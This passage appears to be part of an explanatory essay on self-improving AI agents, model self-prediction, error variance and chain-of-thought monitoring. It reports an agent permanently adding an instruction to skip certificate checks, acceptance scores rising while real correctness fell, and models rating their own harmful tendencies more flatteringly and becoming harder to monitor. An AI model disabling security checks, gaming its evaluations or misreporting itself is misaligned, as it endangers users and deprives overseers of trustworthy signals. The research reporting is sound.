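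Something similar happens in real systems. Pu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Song and others as evidence that the scores used to accept updates can rise while independently measured correctness falls. They also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one program rewrites both a second program and its own method of rewriting. Some of the test tasks involved websites with self-issued security certificates, and the rewriting program added a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. The wrong river figure could survive in the same way if the tests never included a large release.

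### Programs that rewrite their own tools

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) keeps Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help. Zhang and colleagues argue that in practice nobody can prove whether a change to an AI system will help. For example, a tool for running tests might help one coding program but hinder another.

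The system begins with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

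Zhang and colleagues used tasks from SWE-bench, a set of programming problems that require changes to existing code. The original agent solved 20.0 per cent of them, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents could not improve the rewriting, and progress soon slowed. In another run, which kept only the latest working version, a bad change made later improvements harder.

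The archive mattered because two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower on SWE-bench than their own parents. A rule that accepted only immediate improvements would have ended that line in round 4. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, uses a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This is closer to Schmidhuber's aim of judging a rewrite by everything that follows from it.

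The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote their tools and working methods, but the language model, the tests, the upkeep of the archive and the method of choosing parents stayed the same. The gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used while improving itself, the best agent solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. This shows that a set of tools can stay useful when the model changes, but not that the two models reason alike. Zhang and colleagues also warn that repeated self-improvement could make a property such as safety worse if the tests don't measure it.

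Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, combined testing with proof. Their agent writes proofs in Lean and can rewrite its own prompts, tools and methods. A problem counts as solved only if Lean accepts the proof, and Lean runs in a part of the system that the agent cannot edit. That part also rejects proofs with gaps, stops the agent from substituting a different theorem, and reverses or rejects any tampering with its files. The language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also stays fixed.

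The practice problems change under fixed rules. The system retires problems that every agent in a generation has solved and adds harder ones once the best agent has mastered a level. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 45.1 per cent of 244 problems it had not practised on, compared with 12.7 per cent for the original agent. In a second run, where the practice problems never changed, the better of the two agents tested solved 32.0 per cent. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the difference between the two runs may be luck.

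Progress was uneven even though Lean checked every proof. An agent from the second generation solved 38.9 per cent of the problems it had not practised, but one from the ninth solved only 11.9 per cent, fewer than the original agent. Lean's checking ensures that each accepted proof is correct, but the next version of the agent may still find fewer proofs. Similarly, if B had to submit a checked proof before every release at the dam, and the axioms were true, a badly rewritten B could not order an unsafe release. It might still fail to find a proof for a release that the town urgently needed.

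### Can a language model predict its own conclusions?

Neither experiment changed the language model that did the reasoning. Other researchers have tested whether models can predict their own behavior, an ability that would be useful to engineers whether or not the models think.

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), they counted this as introspection only if a model predicted its own answers better than another model with the same information could. The trained models met this standard. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own answers better than other models do, but attributes this to the concepts each model has learned rather than to any awareness of how it works. It also describes an experiment by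 Laine and colleagues that is closer to A's problem. Models had to predict which of two equally suitable rules they would follow, and every model did only slightly better than chance.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict the conclusion that the same model would reach a moment later, after reasoning. Each model first reasoned through a moral dilemma ten times, which showed how often it chose each of two options. It then had to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. Across all the paper's tasks, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

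The result for GPT-5.2 may have a simpler explanation. Naphade and colleagues found that, in another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, a model could come closer to its reasoned answer by considering the dilemma more carefully, without using any information about itself. This would not explain why models predicted themselves better than others did.

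Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found much less self-knowledge when they asked about general tendencies instead of single answers. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests. One set recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many school and university subjects. The table shows how well different predictions tracked a model's behaviour, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless:

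| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's statement about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' statements about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
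| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself seem mostly to describe AI assistants in general, but in a more flattering way. Where a high rate of some behaviour would be harmful, models' estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. The most advanced models, including GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. Engineers who wanted to know how B would behave would usually learn more by testing similar programs than by asking B. But similar programs are a poor guide to behaviour that varies a lot between models. In one set of tests, on whether agents follow policies while using tools, the correlation between a model's behaviour and that of other models was −0.09.

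Blandfort and Pawar then retrained some models to predict their own behaviour. Training like Binder's raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting its answers to single prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, on kinds of question it had not trained on. Its statements about its general tendencies hardly improved, with a correlation of 0.18 before and 0.19 after. Training on records of its general behaviour worked better for the tendency in question but also changed that tendency, so the model's statements partly described how it had behaved before the training. This change was about five times as large in Llama as in Gemma, another model. A program that learns how it reasons may therefore have to check whether what it learned is still true.

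Training can also give a model a trait that the model then describes fairly well. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give random weights to the features of a choice. The models' statements about these weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, while untrained models' guesses had correlations near zero. But the training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could repeat without observing how it decides. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for special access to one's own states as mixed overall. In one study it cites, models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models.

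No model in these experiments was asked to predict a successor that did not yet exist. The closest evidence comes from Blandfort and Pawar's comparison between models. After models had seen the test questions, their statements about themselves correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models. On this evidence, a model's statements about itself predict another model's behaviour almost as well as its own, but they predict neither well.

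### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from this variation. They divided the error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance.**

Suppose the river can carry 400 cubic metres a second. One program always answers 500, and another answers 300 half the time and 500 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 10,000, but the first program's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first program and 1 for the second.

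Hägele and colleagues ran several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, they split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer group, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

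These results come from repeated runs of one fixed model, not a retrained or new one. If A worked like these models, it could reach a different conclusion tomorrow even if its code stayed the same. A could reduce the variation by running its reasoning many times and averaging the answers. In tests with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to their number but left the bias unchanged. Averaging would therefore help the program whose answers vary between 300 and 500, but not the one that always answers 500. It is also less useful for actions, since A cannot release the water ten times and average the results.

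Engineers could also compare two versions of a model by reading the reasoning each writes before answering. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several reasons for caution. In one study of openly available models, between 30 and 60 per cent of the written steps had little effect on the answer. In another, strings of dots could replace readable steps. Two versions might therefore write similar arguments but reach their answers in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves engineers less to compare.
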